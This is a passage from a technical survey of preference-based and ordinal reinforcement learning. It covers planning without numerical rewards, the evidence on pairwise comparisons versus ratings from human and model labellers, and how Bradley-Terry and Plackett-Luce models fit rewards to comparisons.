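The labeller in the counterexample violates consistency. The labeller prefers silence, heads and a beep to silence, heads and silence, but this preference reverses when both are mixed with even a small chance of a silent trajectory whose first toss lands tails. Consistency is one half of von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which also requires the converse. Under consistency alone, mixing can turn a strict preference into indifference but can't reverse it.

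Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that if the order is complete, transitive and consistent, there is an optimal policy that makes no random choices. Write $D^\pi(h)$ for the lottery over complete trajectories that an agent faces if it has reached history $h$ and follows policy $\pi$ from there. Write $D^\pi(h \cdot a)$ for the lottery if it first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. A policy is optimal if

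$$D^\pi(h) \succsim D^\pi(h \cdot a)$$

for every history $h$ that can occur before the end and every action $a$. In other words, it is enough to check that no single departure from the policy leads to a better lottery.

The proof builds the policy backwards. At the last decision, each action gives a lottery over finished trajectories, and the agent takes the action with the best lottery. One step earlier, each action leads to one of several observations, and the agent already has a best continuation after each of them. By consistency, switching one branch to its best continuation never makes the whole mixture worse. Switching the branches one at a time therefore shows that using the best continuation in every branch is at least as good as any alternative. The agent can then compare its actions assuming it will act well later, and pick the best. The same argument is repeated for each earlier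 step.

The robot with the cup has one real decision, at the kitchen door, so the labeller only has to say whether a slow but certain delivery is better than an 80% chance of a quick delivery and a 20% chance of a spill. If it is, we know the long way is optimal without assigning a numerical reward to a spill.

The Bellman equation is a special case. If a reward function $r$ expresses the order, then one lottery is better than another exactly when its average total reward is higher. Writing $\rho(o \mid h,a)$ for the probability of observation $o$, the condition above becomes

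$$V_\pi(h) = \max_a \Big[\, r(h) + \sum_o \rho(o \mid h,a)\, V_\pi(h \cdot (a,o)) \Big].$$

This is the familiar equation without a discount, and with histories in place of states.

The theorem does less to avoid numbers than it seems, because a labeller who can rank every lottery has implicitly supplied the magnitudes if the order also satisfies independence and continuity. It is most useful for consistent orders that violate independence or continuity, since these have optimal policies even though no reward expresses them. The labeller who rejects any risk of an unacceptable event can have such an order. In the version that Colaço Carr and colleagues construct, this labeller is indifferent between two plans with the same positive chance of the event, whatever else the plans lead to, so the order violates independence as well as continuity.

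### A goal with a tie-breaker

Their other example is a goal with a tie-breaker. The labeller ranks lotteries by the average of one quantity, $u_1$, and uses the average of a second, $u_2$, only to break ties. For the robot, let $u_1$ be 1 for a delivery and 0 for a spill, and let $u_2$ be minus the number of steps. The robot should then put avoiding spills first and save time only when doing so adds no risk of a spill.

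Suppose a second safe route takes five steps. The gap has an average $u_1$ of 0.8 and both safe routes have 1, so the gap ranks below both. The tie-breaker then ranks the four-step route above the five-step one. This order satisfies independence, and therefore consistency, so an optimal policy exists in any task of this kind.

However, it violates continuity because no gamble between a quick delivery and a spill is exactly as good as a certain slow delivery. If the gamble includes any chance of a spill, its average $u_1$ is below 1, so it is worse than the slow delivery. With no chance of a spill, the gamble is just a certain quick delivery, which is better.

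A reward of −1 per step with a large penalty for a spill can only approximate the goal, because under any finite penalty the robot will still accept a small enough risk of a spill to save steps. With a penalty of 1,000, it will take a gap that saves two steps if the chance of a spill is below 1 in 500. Raising the penalty to a million lowers that threshold to 1 in 500,000.

This may not matter for a particular kitchen. If the only gap has a 20% chance of a spill, any penalty above 10 makes the robot take the long way. In any task with finitely many states, actions and steps, some penalty is large enough to give the same optimal policy as the tie-breaking goal. But no reward can match the labeller's order over all possible lotteries, so the designer has to know something about the odds to choose a large enough penalty.

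### When only single-step rewards have a ranking

If the labeller can rank the rewards for single steps but can't rank lotteries, the order no longer determines a best policy, so choosing one requires something more. Weng compares two options. Both convert Weng's counts of how often each reward level occurs, which give later rewards less weight, into shares of the total.

The *reference-point criterion* compares these shares with a chosen reference distribution. A policy's score is

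$$\sum_i f_i\, \tilde{F}_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the share of level $i$ among the policy's rewards and $\tilde{F}_i$ is the share of the reference at level $i$ or below. The score is the probability that a random reward from the policy is at least as good as a random reward from the reference. The reference could be a single reward level, or the distribution that some known policy produces.

Under the *quantile criterion*, the agent instead maximises the reward level that marks off the bottom share $\tau$ of the distribution, for a chosen $\tau$. For $\tau = 0.5$, this level is the median. For $\tau = 0.05$, it is the level that the agent reaches or exceeds 95% of the time.

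The 2011 example from the previous section shows how much these choices matter. Always choosing $a$ gives only small rewards, while always choosing $b$ gives, after discounting, 80% big rewards and 20% nothing.

| Criterion | Always $a$ | Always $b$ | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: the rewards of always $a$ | 1 | 0.8 | $a$ |
| Reference: the rewards of always $b$ | 0.2 | 0.84 | $b$ |
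| Reference: all three levels equally often | 0.67 | 0.87 | $b$ |
| Quantile, $\tau = 0.1$ | small | nothing | $a$ |
| Quantile, $\tau = 0.5$ | small | big | $b$ |

The reference-point criterion reintroduces numerical rewards, because applying it is equivalent to solving an ordinary MDP in which the reward for level $i$ is $\tilde{F}_i$. A reference that contains every level equally often gives evenly spaced rewards. Weng argues that a carefully chosen reference is easier to justify than arbitrary numbers, but concedes that the difficulty now lies in choosing the reference. In the table, each policy wins when it is the reference.

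Quantiles depend only on the order, so the size of extreme outcomes doesn't affect them, but they violate consistency. In one of Weng's examples, policy $N$ gives the lowest of three levels 48% of the time and the highest 52%, while $N'$ gives the lowest 38% and the middle 62%. By the median, $N$ is better. If each is mixed half and half with a third policy that gives the lowest level 60% of the time and the middle level 40%, the preference reverses. The first mixture gives the lowest level 54% of the time, so its median falls to that level, while the second gives it only 49% of the time, so its median stays in the middle. The best choice in a state can therefore depend on how the agent might have got there. Weng proves that for any fixed starting state there is still a best stationary policy without random choices, and finds it with linear programming instead of the Bellman equation.

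A designer willing to optimize the $\tau$-quantile of outcomes instead of their average can also plan from a ranking of whole trajectories. *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* (Gilbert, Weng and Xu, 2016) does this with a binary search. For each target outcome, the algorithm finds the policy with the highest chance of beating it. This step solves an ordinary MDP with a reward of 1 for beating the target and 0 otherwise, so it needs no other reward values. If the chance is above $1 - \tau$, the algorithm raises the target, and otherwise it lowers it. With a thousand distinguishable outcomes, ten rounds are enough.

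For the robot with the cup, going through the gap is better when policies are compared by the median, since more than half of the attempts end in a quick delivery. The long way is better when $\tau$ is below 0.2. These results stay the same if the cup contains acid, so the designer has to consider the cup's contents when choosing $\tau$.

The resulting policy has to track what the agent has achieved so far, because the right action depends on how close the agent is to the target. It also requires commitment, since a plan that is best at the start may not look best later. Gilbert and colleagues have the agent stick to the original plan. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) similarly track progress when rewards are numerical. They add a running total of past rewards to the state so that dynamic programming can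 optimise many objectives other than the average, such as the average of the worst outcomes.

### Ordinal search and learning

Monte Carlo tree search is a planning method, known from game-playing programs, that simulates many continuations and explores the most promising actions in more depth. It normally rates an action by its average result. *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Joppen and Fürnkranz, 2021) replaces the average with the *Borda score*, the probability that a random result of the action beats a random result of another available action, with ties counting half. This is close to Weng's criterion with the agent's other available actions as the reference.

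Joppen and Fürnkranz tested ordinal search on seven video games with four computing budgets each, tuning every algorithm separately for each of the 28 settings. Among five algorithms, ordinal search had an average rank of 1.6 and ordinary tree search 2.5. Ordinary tree search used one simple formula to turn wins and points into numbers, and Joppen and Fürnkranz acknowledge that better numbers would probably improve it. The result is good evidence that ordinal search saves design work, but weaker evidence that it plays better than ordinary tree search with a well-designed reward.

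With two options, the Borda rule picks whichever wins more often, however small the margin. Joppen and Fürnkranz note that it would accept a medical treatment that kills 49% of patients if it helped the rest. Their remedy, which resembles the tie-breaking goal, has two stages. The first distinguishes only between death and survival and removes treatments with significantly worse survival. The second compares the remaining treatments using the full ranking. In a simulation with 500 treatments per run and the same exploration setting for both rules, the two-stage rule caused an average of 2.4 deaths, compared with 61.3 for the plain Borda rule. Average wellbeing was slightly lower under the two-stage rule, at 0.70 compared with 0.75.

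*Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz, 2019) applies the same idea to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. The ordinal version estimates how often each reward level follows an action, and chooses the action most likely to get a better reward than the others. On Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a two-part arm, the neural-network version succeeded almost every time after 1,000 training episodes, as did the standard algorithm with its usual rewards. When the experimenters changed the reward values but kept their order, the standard algorithm's success rate fell to 60%.

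That comparison doesn't test what happens when the gaps between rewards are wrong. The experimenters subtracted the lowest reward from every reward and divided by 100, a positive affine transformation that keeps the relative sizes of the gaps the same. The drop may mostly reflect the learning algorithm's sensitivity to reward scale. The method's derivation also assumes that each action has only one possible result, which excludes the randomness in the environment that makes ordinal planning hard.

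### Dynamic programs on ordered sets

In *Dynamic Programs on Partially Ordered Sets*, Stachurski and Sargent (2025) further separate dynamic programming from numbers by letting the value of a policy be an element of any partially ordered set, such as a probability distribution. Each policy has an operator that takes a value for the future and returns the value of following the policy for one step and then receiving that future. The operator must preserve order, so a better future can't make the present worse. This is a more abstract form of Mitten's monotonicity. The lifetime value of a policy is the value that its operator leaves unchanged.

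For a finite set of policies, an optimal policy exists if two further conditions hold. First, for any value of the future, some policy must be at least as good as all others for the next step. Second, if applying a policy's operator once improves a value, that value must lie below the policy's lifetime value, and if it makes the value worse, the value must lie above it. The optimal policy's value is then the only solution of the Bellman equation, and policy improvement reaches an optimal policy in finitely many steps.

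An order over trajectories usually fails to meet the requirement that some policy be at least as good as all others. If stochastic dominance is the only way to compare lotteries, the robot at the kitchen door has no such policy, because neither the gap nor the long way dominates the other.

*Isomorphic Dynamic Programs* (Stachurski and Zhang, 2026) shows when two such problems have the same optimal policies. There must be a one-to-one translation between their values that preserves order in both directions, and applying a policy's operator before or after translating must give the same result. Squaring rewards can change the best policy, as noted earlier, but squaring positive values does not if the rule that combines future values is also changed so that it still corresponds to averaging the original values. In a two-sector economic model, solving a translated problem made the computed values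 about 100 times more accurate on average.

These results show which parts of dynamic programming depend only on order, but they take the operators as given. In both papers' main examples, the operators contain a numerical reward function, so the theory doesn't remove the need to find out what the labeller wants.

### How many lotteries would a labeller have to compare?

Planning backwards from a labeller's answers requires choosing the best of the available lotteries at every history that can occur. With $m$ actions, $k$ possible observations after each action, one starting point and $T$ steps, that takes

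$$(m-1)\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(mk)^t$$

comparisons. For the beeping robot, with two actions, two results of each toss and two moves, this is 5. With ten moves it is 349,525, and with twenty it is about 367 billion. The questions also get harder towards the start of the task. With ten moves, each lottery in the question about the first move can contain 1,024 different trajectories.

Most tasks have structure that reduces the number of comparisons needed. Colaço Carr and colleagues show that an agent can ignore parts of its history if two conditions hold. The features it remembers must be enough to predict what comes next, and the labeller's preferences must depend only on how often each combination of feature and action occurs, possibly weighted differently at different times. One comparison per feature and time step is then enough to choose between two actions. With 100 features and ten steps,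 choosing between two actions takes at most 1,000 comparisons, which is feasible but still a lot of gambles for a person to judge.

An alternative is to estimate the numbers behind the order and use them to compute the best policy. For path problems, Henig proposed an interactive method that estimates the person's value function and uses it to search for the best path. Numbers are also useful when the odds change. A labeller who prefers the long way when the gap works 80% of the time has not revealed what they would prefer at 95%, so a robot that relies on lottery comparisons would have to ask again. If it knew the labeller's break-even probability, it could choose for any gap without asking again.

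## Why are text and robot behaviour judged by comparison instead of by score?

Labellers can compare two replies or two robot attempts without a shared scale. They could supply the missing numbers directly by scoring each one, for example from 1 to 7, but two people can mean different things by a 5, and one person's standards can shift during a session. Most of the evidence favours comparisons for ranking, but scores do better in some tests and contain information that comparisons lack.

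### Collecting comparisons of text

A language model writes two or more replies to one prompt, and a labeller picks the better one or ranks them all. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had a model write five replies to each of 5,200 instructions, giving ten possible pairs per instruction. For each pair they collected, the labeller chose "response 1", "response 2" or "equal" based on accuracy, coherence, harmlessness and personal judgement.

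Other protocols use different answer options. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gave labellers five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), labellers chose A, B or a tie without knowing which model had written each reply.

Text quality has no natural unit. Bansal and colleagues give the example of asking for a Shakespearean-style poem about roses and a lake. Most people could say which of two such poems they prefer, but would struggle to say whether the better one deserves a 5 or a 6.

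### Collecting comparisons of robot behaviour

For robots, the labeller usually compares two short clips. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 comparisons of a simulated robot driving off-road for *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. Both clips in a pair had the same start, goal and obstacles. Many protocols also let the labeller express no preference.

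Identical starts are easy to arrange in a simulator, but Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) point out in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* that these starts can be difficult to reproduce on a physical robot. Repeated trial runs also take time and can be dangerous while the robot is still unreliable.

Akrour (2024), in *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, describes how Christiano and colleagues collected their comparisons in 2017. Paid workers read instructions for the task or played the Atari game for five minutes, then judged pairs of clips at three to five seconds per pair. They were told to judge the actions in the clip and ignore the agent's situation, such as how many lives it had left. Each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. One simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is hard to describe in a hand-written reward.

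Writing a reward by hand often takes trial and error. Akrour notes that rewards have to balance conflicting aims, and that a slight change to a reward can produce very different behaviour. Demonstrations avoid this problem, but they work best for tasks that people already know how to do, and they leave the agent little room to find a new solution. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *PrefO2O* that comparisons are often easier to provide than demonstrations because the person doesn't have to supply precise actions. However, researchers typically have to collect new comparisons for each task.

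Labellers can also compare more than two clips at once. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten reinforcement learning practitioners spent 21 minutes with each of two tools, one for judging pairs and one for judging groups. They found the pair tool easier to use, but the group tool produced the better policy in seven of ten sessions. With so few participants, that difference could be due to chance.

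### Problems with scores

*Ratings are Overrated!*, a 2015 review, argues that people use rating scales in different ways. Two people may find a device equally easy to use, but one calls it "very easy" and the other "extremely easy". The steps on one person's scale may also be uneven. Someone who rarely uses the ends of a five-point scale may see a bigger difference between 4 and 5 than between 3 and 4.

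If that is right, scores don't supply the missing magnitudes, because an average score is meaningful only if the steps between scores are equal. The review concludes that scores are ordinal information written as numbers, and that averaging them is a mistake. The mistake may sometimes be harmless in practice, because the review also cites a dataset in which a standard correlation, which treats ratings as true numbers, compared well with one that uses only their order.

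In data from Bansal and colleagues, human labellers and the language model GPT-3.5 used the same scale differently. The humans gave many replies a perfect 7, while GPT-3.5 gave a 7 to fewer than 5% of the same replies. About 80% of replies scored above 4, so most scores were 5, 6 or 7, which makes ties common.

Scores can also depend on the order in which people see things. Yannakakis and Hallam (2011), in *Rating vs. Preference*, had 76 children aged 8 to 10 play pairs of variants of a physical game, in both orders. The children rated how much fun each variant was and said which of the two was more fun. They tended to give a higher rating to the variant they played second, but order had no significant effect on their direct choices. They also gave both variants the same rating in 35 of the 105 pairs. The reported correlation implies that ratings and choices agreed in 65 of the other 70.

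Their second study, which asked 36 adults about seven feelings after they played a computer game, had less clear results. Order significantly affected the ratings for four of the feelings and the comparisons for none. But with all seven pooled, neither method showed a significant order effect, and people favoured the same position in both orders slightly more often when comparing (35% of cases) than when rating (31%).

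### Tests of scoring against comparing

There is a simple argument that scores must be at least as informative as comparisons: anyone who has the scores can sort them and read off every comparison. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, point out that this assumes people make the same errors either way. They tested the assumption with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each task had 100 workers, randomly assigned to score items or compare them. The researchers then converted the scores into comparisons and counted the errors. A follow-up, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), gives these revised figures:

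| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time when comparing | Median time when scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Counts of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
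| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing led to fewer errors than scoring on six of the seven tasks. The exception was taglines, which are the closest to the text that chatbots write. Taglines and search results have no correct answers, so their "error" is how often workers disagreed with each other, and 44% is close to the 50% that coin flips would give. In the original 2014 figures, comparing led to fewer errors on all seven tasks, and the gap for distances was much larger, with a scoring error of 46% instead of 20%.

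Comparing was also quicker on every task, but the design may explain part of this, because workers who compared gave one answer for every two items, while workers who scored gave two.

A lower error rate doesn't settle which method is better, because a score between 0 and 100 can contain much more information than a choice between two items. Shah and colleagues therefore also considered how well each method recovers the items' true values. If workers give $n$ scores spread evenly over $d$ items, and $\sigma_c^2$ is the variance of the errors in those scores, then the best achievable average squared error per item is

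$$\sigma_c^2\,\frac{d}{n}.$$

For comparisons, the error also grows with $d/n$, but it depends on the noise in comparisons and how far apart the items are. The better method therefore depends on how noisy each one is, not on the number of items or answers. The theory is too imprecise to give an exact threshold. Shah and colleagues advise trying both methods on a few items with known answers.

They applied this to three of the tasks, using answers from five workers per method. Comparisons recovered the order of the items better than scores did on all three, and gave more accurate values for distances and piano notes. For spelling mistakes, the two methods were about equally accurate, with average squared errors of 0.358 for comparisons and 0.350 for scores.

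More recently, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 experts to judge the same 150 Chinese paintings by both comparison and rating on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. Agreement among the experts was 0.80 for comparisons and 0.70 for ratings, on a measure where 1 means that all experts rank the paintings identically. The gap tended to be larger for more subjective qualities. Each expert made about twelve times as many comparisons as ratings, but the advantage remained when the researchers equalised the numbers.

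*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) reports similar evidence for text. It compared two ways of ranking words and phrases by how positive or negative they are: having people rate each term, and having them pick the most and least positive of four. Picking gave more reliable rankings, especially for phrases.

Some results favour scores. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) examined pairs of texts that a language model's direct scores and scores fitted to human comparisons ranked in opposite orders. Apart from ties, four new annotators agreed with the model's scores in all but one case. The two sets of scores differed in both labeller and format, so this result doesn't show that people should give scores. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated segments of simulated robot movement and generally didn't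 find it difficult.

The two formats may also measure different things. Bansal and colleagues found that people's ratings and comparisons of the same replies disagreed 58% of the time. That rate is much higher than in the children's study, partly because it counts a tie in one format and a choice in the other as a disagreement. But in other cases, people rated the denser reply higher but preferred the more accurate one when they saw the two together.

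It is hard to find a neutral test of whether comparisons or ratings are better for training, because the result can depend on which of the two the evaluators use. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on comparisons and another on ratings, and used each to pick the best of several replies. When people judged the results by comparison, the comparison-trained system beat the original language model by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained system beat it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the rating-trained system had the larger lead, 5 points against 4.

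### How often labellers agree

In the study by Bansal and colleagues, a fourth person's comparisons matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side said "equal". People don't always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same reply 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first said "much better" and 59% when they had said "slightly better". So some of the disagreement between people probably comes from inconsistent judgement rather than different tastes.

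These samples are small, but they suggest that people are less consistent when comparing pairs that are close in quality. A learner can infer the size of a quality gap from error rates only if this is true.

Removing a few careless labellers is unlikely to solve the problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured each annotator's consistency in one dataset and found a continuous range, with no separate group of bad annotators. Clearer criteria seem to help more. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators using an explicit protocol with four possible answers all gave the same answer for 70 of 100 pairs. *JudgeProfile* (2026) found that people and language models agreed more about selected attributes of a reply than about which reply was better overall.

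### What a comparison leaves out

A single comparison doesn't record how much better the preferred response or behaviour is. Allowing answers such as "much better" and "slightly better" recovers some of this information, and a labeller could also say how much they would pay to get one instead of the other.

A comparison doesn't record the reason for a preference. Someone may prefer one route for a robot because it is shorter, smoother or further from obstacles, which is why Nayak and colleagues also asked for reasons. Overall scores have the same weakness. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), factual errors and inconsistencies had little influence on the overall scores people gave replies, so a reply with a serious mistake could still get a good score.

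The third thing comparisons lose is a common scale across prompts or tasks. Suppose a labeller compares two good poems, then two medical answers that are both dangerously wrong. The labeller picks a winner each time, but these choices don't show that the worse poem is a better reply than the better medical answer. Giving each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down would show this. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) makes the general point that ratings contain information about the items' average quality that comparisons lack.

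Comparisons can link items indirectly. If A beats B and B beats C, then A is probably better than C. But labellers normally compare replies to the same prompt, so no such chain connects replies to different prompts. Similarly, in the Mechanical Turk experiments, the researchers couldn't estimate people's ages from the comparisons because the pairs did not link all the photographs.

Combining ratings with comparisons can restore a common scale. Zhao and colleagues chose paintings whose ratings the experts largely agreed on, used them as fixed points on the scale from 1 to 5, and ordered the rest by comparison. They converted the comparisons into scores with two statistical methods. The two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.16 points with the fixed points and 0.28 without them. Goldberger and Rudi suggest using ratings to identify roughly which items are good, then comparisons to separate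 the best ones.

### Language models as labellers

Developers increasingly use language models instead of human labellers, which makes feedback cheaper. Bansal and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 much the same task as their human labellers. Because a model's choice can depend on which reply comes first, they showed it each pair in both orders and recorded "equal" if its answer changed. GPT-3.5's comparisons matched the human majority 60.5% of the time, almost as often as a fourth human labeller's did.

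Language models used as judges agree with each other fairly often. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) reports average agreement of 78%, and agreement was lowest when the replies came from two similar models. In *JudgeProfile*, the average across 171 pairs of judge models was 77% on a single reading. This doesn't show that the models agree with people, since they could share biases.

For robots, the labeller can be a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. The method RL-VLM-F gives such a model two images and a description of the task. The model analyses the images in words, then chooses the one that shows more progress. According to Katkuri and colleagues, this worked better on every task tested than asking the model for a score.

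Models seem to have trouble with rating scales too. Zhao and colleagues trained a vision-language model on its own judgements of paintings, then measured how well its rankings matched those of experts, with 1 as a perfect match. Training on its direct scores gave 0.56 and training on its comparisons gave 0.63. Converting the comparisons into scores on a common scale before training gave 0.71.

A model can also rank several images at once, a task that can tire human raters. Katkuri and colleagues had a model rank three, four or five images of a simulated robot arm at a time. In two of three tasks, a method trained on these rankings had the highest average success rate among the preference-based methods.

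Scores from a model can still be useful. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) had a language model score replies for quality of care in conversations about dementia. The higher-scoring reply matched the human majority's choice in 81% of 400 pairs. Larger differences in score also tended to go with clearer human preferences, so the scores captured some of the strength of preference that a simple choice leaves out.

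### Tasks that already have a reward

Some tasks don't need labellers. Many games have a score or a winner that can serve as the reward. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a program can check the result and give a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Since there are only two outcomes, nobody has to decide how much better one result is than another.

Researchers often test preference-based methods on tasks with a known reward. A program simulates the labeller by comparing the true rewards of two segments, sometimes with mistakes added on purpose. Abdelkareem and colleagues describe one such benchmark, in which two leading methods did well when the simulated labeller made no mistakes and much worse when it did. Akrour cautions that little is known about how closely simulated labellers resemble real ones.

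Comparisons can be useful even when a task has a reward. Akrour reports that in the Atari experiments by Christiano and colleagues, human comparisons worked nearly as well as simulated ones based on the true reward. The human comparisons gave the agent more helpful guidance in the racing game Enduro but failed in Q*bert, which Akrour considers too abstract for people to judge from clips. Nayak and colleagues added a reward learned from comparisons to their robot's existing reward for reaching the goal safely. The robot's success rate rose from 67.5% to 77.5%, and in the example they show, it also stayed further from obstacles.

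## How is a reward fitted to comparisons?

The usual approach starts by finding a reward that gives the preferred trajectories higher returns. No reward can match every comparison if labellers contradict themselves or each other, so most methods use a statistical model of how labellers choose and find the reward that makes the recorded answers most probable.

### From noisy judgements to a probability

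Suppose a labeller perceives each trajectory's return with a random error and picks the trajectory whose return seems larger. If the true returns are $R_1$ and $R_2$ and the errors are $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, the labeller picks the first trajectory when $R_1 + \varepsilon_1 > R_2 + \varepsilon_2$. How often this happens depends on the gap $\Delta = R_1 - R_2$ and on the distribution of the errors.

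The standard assumption is that the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve for which the probability of an error below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$. If the first error is $x$, the first trajectory wins whenever the second error is below $x + \Delta$. Averaging over all values of $x$ gives

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-x}\exp(-e^{-x})\,\exp(-e^{-(x+\Delta)})\,dx = \int_0^\infty e^{-u(1+e^{-\Delta})}\,du = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}},$$

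where the second step substitutes $u = e^{-x}$. The result is the logistic curve, written $\sigma(\Delta)$. Multiplying top and bottom by $e^{R_1}$ gives the equivalent form

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) proves the same result for two replies to a prompt. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

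With the returns from the cup example, a labeller would prefer a quick delivery (8) to a slow one (6) 88% of the time. They would prefer a spill (−12) to a slow delivery only about once in 66 million comparisons.

If the errors follow a normal distribution instead, the result is Thurstone's 1927 model, which has a similar S-shaped curve. Sun and Shen say the logistic version is popular because it fits data better and is mathematically simpler.

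They also derive the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that each labeller is perfectly consistent but has personal biases, so the randomness comes from which labeller happens to get the question. The formula is the same, but a preference probability of 70% could mean that each labeller's answers vary or that 30% of labellers consistently disagree with the rest. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) allows for both by giving each labeller their own utilities as well as random errors. The standard procedure still pools everyone's answers and fits a single reward.

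### The loss and one update

Let $\mu$ be 1 if the labeller preferred the first trajectory and 0 if they preferred the second. The cross-entropy loss for that comparison is

$$L = -\mu \ln \sigma(\Delta) - (1-\mu)\ln\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big).$$

The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's answer. Minimising the sum of these losses over all comparisons makes the whole set of answers as probable as possible under the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

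The derivative of the loss has a simple form:

$$\frac{dL}{d\Delta} = \sigma(\Delta) - \mu.$$

Training changes $\Delta$ in the opposite direction, in proportion to the difference between the label and the prediction.

Suppose the model gives two segments returns of 1.2 and 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the model gives a 0.69 probability that a labeller will prefer the first segment. If the labeller does, the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37 and the update increases the gap in proportion to 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. If we could adjust the two returns directly with a step size of 0.1, they would become 1.231 and 0.369, and the predicted probability would rise to 0.70. If the labeller prefers the second segment instead, the loss is 1.17 and the update decreases the gap in proportion to 0.69.

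The push on the two scores is close to 1 when the model confidently predicts the wrong winner, 0.5 when the scores are equal, and near 0 only when the model is confident and right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) incorrectly describes the push as largest when the scores are similar.

Earlier methods often used other losses. Wirth and colleagues list several that used the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the winner's return minus the loser's. When $\Delta$ is 0.8, the loss is 0.2 and the push is 1. Once $\Delta$ reaches 1, the push stops. The hinge loss doesn't require a model of how labellers make mistakes, but it doesn't give a probability for each answer.

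### Scoring steps and scoring answers

In robotics and games, the reward model is usually a neural network that scores single steps, although the labels are about segments. The algorithm runs the network on every step of both segments, adds up the scores for each segment and applies the loss to the difference. If $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L = \big(\sigma(\Delta) - \mu\big)\Big(\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta\, r_\theta(s^1_t, a^1_t) - \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta\, r_\theta(s^2_t, a^2_t)\Big).$$

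If the return of 1.2 came from three steps with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, each score gets an upward push of 0.31. The score of each step in the other segment gets a downward push of the same size. If the same step occurs once in each segment, its two pushes cancel.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained networks this way on clips of one to two seconds. They didn't discount later rewards within a clip, which assumes that labellers don't care when in the clip something happens. They also tried fitting the network to each clip's true total reward instead of to comparisons. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that the totals were hard to predict. On the Atari games, where the rewards had been reduced to little more than their sign, neither method was consistently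 better.

A reward model for text usually gives one score to a complete answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how developers add a small linear layer to a language model to turn its final internal state into a single number. The network produces an output at every token (a word or piece of a word), but according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the standard method uses only the output at the last token, both in training and in use. By then the model has processed the prompt and the whole answer, so the score can reflect both.

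The original Bradley-Terry model estimates a separate score for each competitor, without a neural network. This works for public chatbot rankings because each chatbot takes part in many comparisons. Sun and Shen cite a ranking with 130 chatbots and more than 1.7 million comparisons. But in reward modelling, each answer typically appears in only one comparison, which is far from enough to estimate its score separately. The reward model therefore has to learn how an answer's features relate to its score, so that it can also score other answers, including ones that nobody has compared. Statisticians had already extended the Bradley-Terry model in this way by 1973, using a weighted sum of features.

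### Rankings of several items

Labellers sometimes rank three or more items at once. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the labeller picks the best item, then the best of those left, and so on. For $K$ items with returns $R_1, \dots, R_K$, listed from best to worst, the probability of the ranking is

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \dots \succ \tau_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{R_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{R_j}}.$$

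With two items, this is the Bradley-Terry model. If three segments have returns of 1.2, 0.4 and 0, the labeller picks the first as best with probability 0.57, then prefers the second to the third with probability 0.60. The full ranking therefore has a probability of 0.34, and its loss, the negative natural log of that probability before rounding, is 1.07.

Another option is to split the ranking into pairs and use the ordinary loss on each. The three pairs here have probabilities of 0.69, 0.77 and 0.60, which multiply to 0.32 instead of 0.34. The results differ because this method treats the pairs as separate judgements, although they all come from one ranking. A ranking of five items gives ten such pairs.

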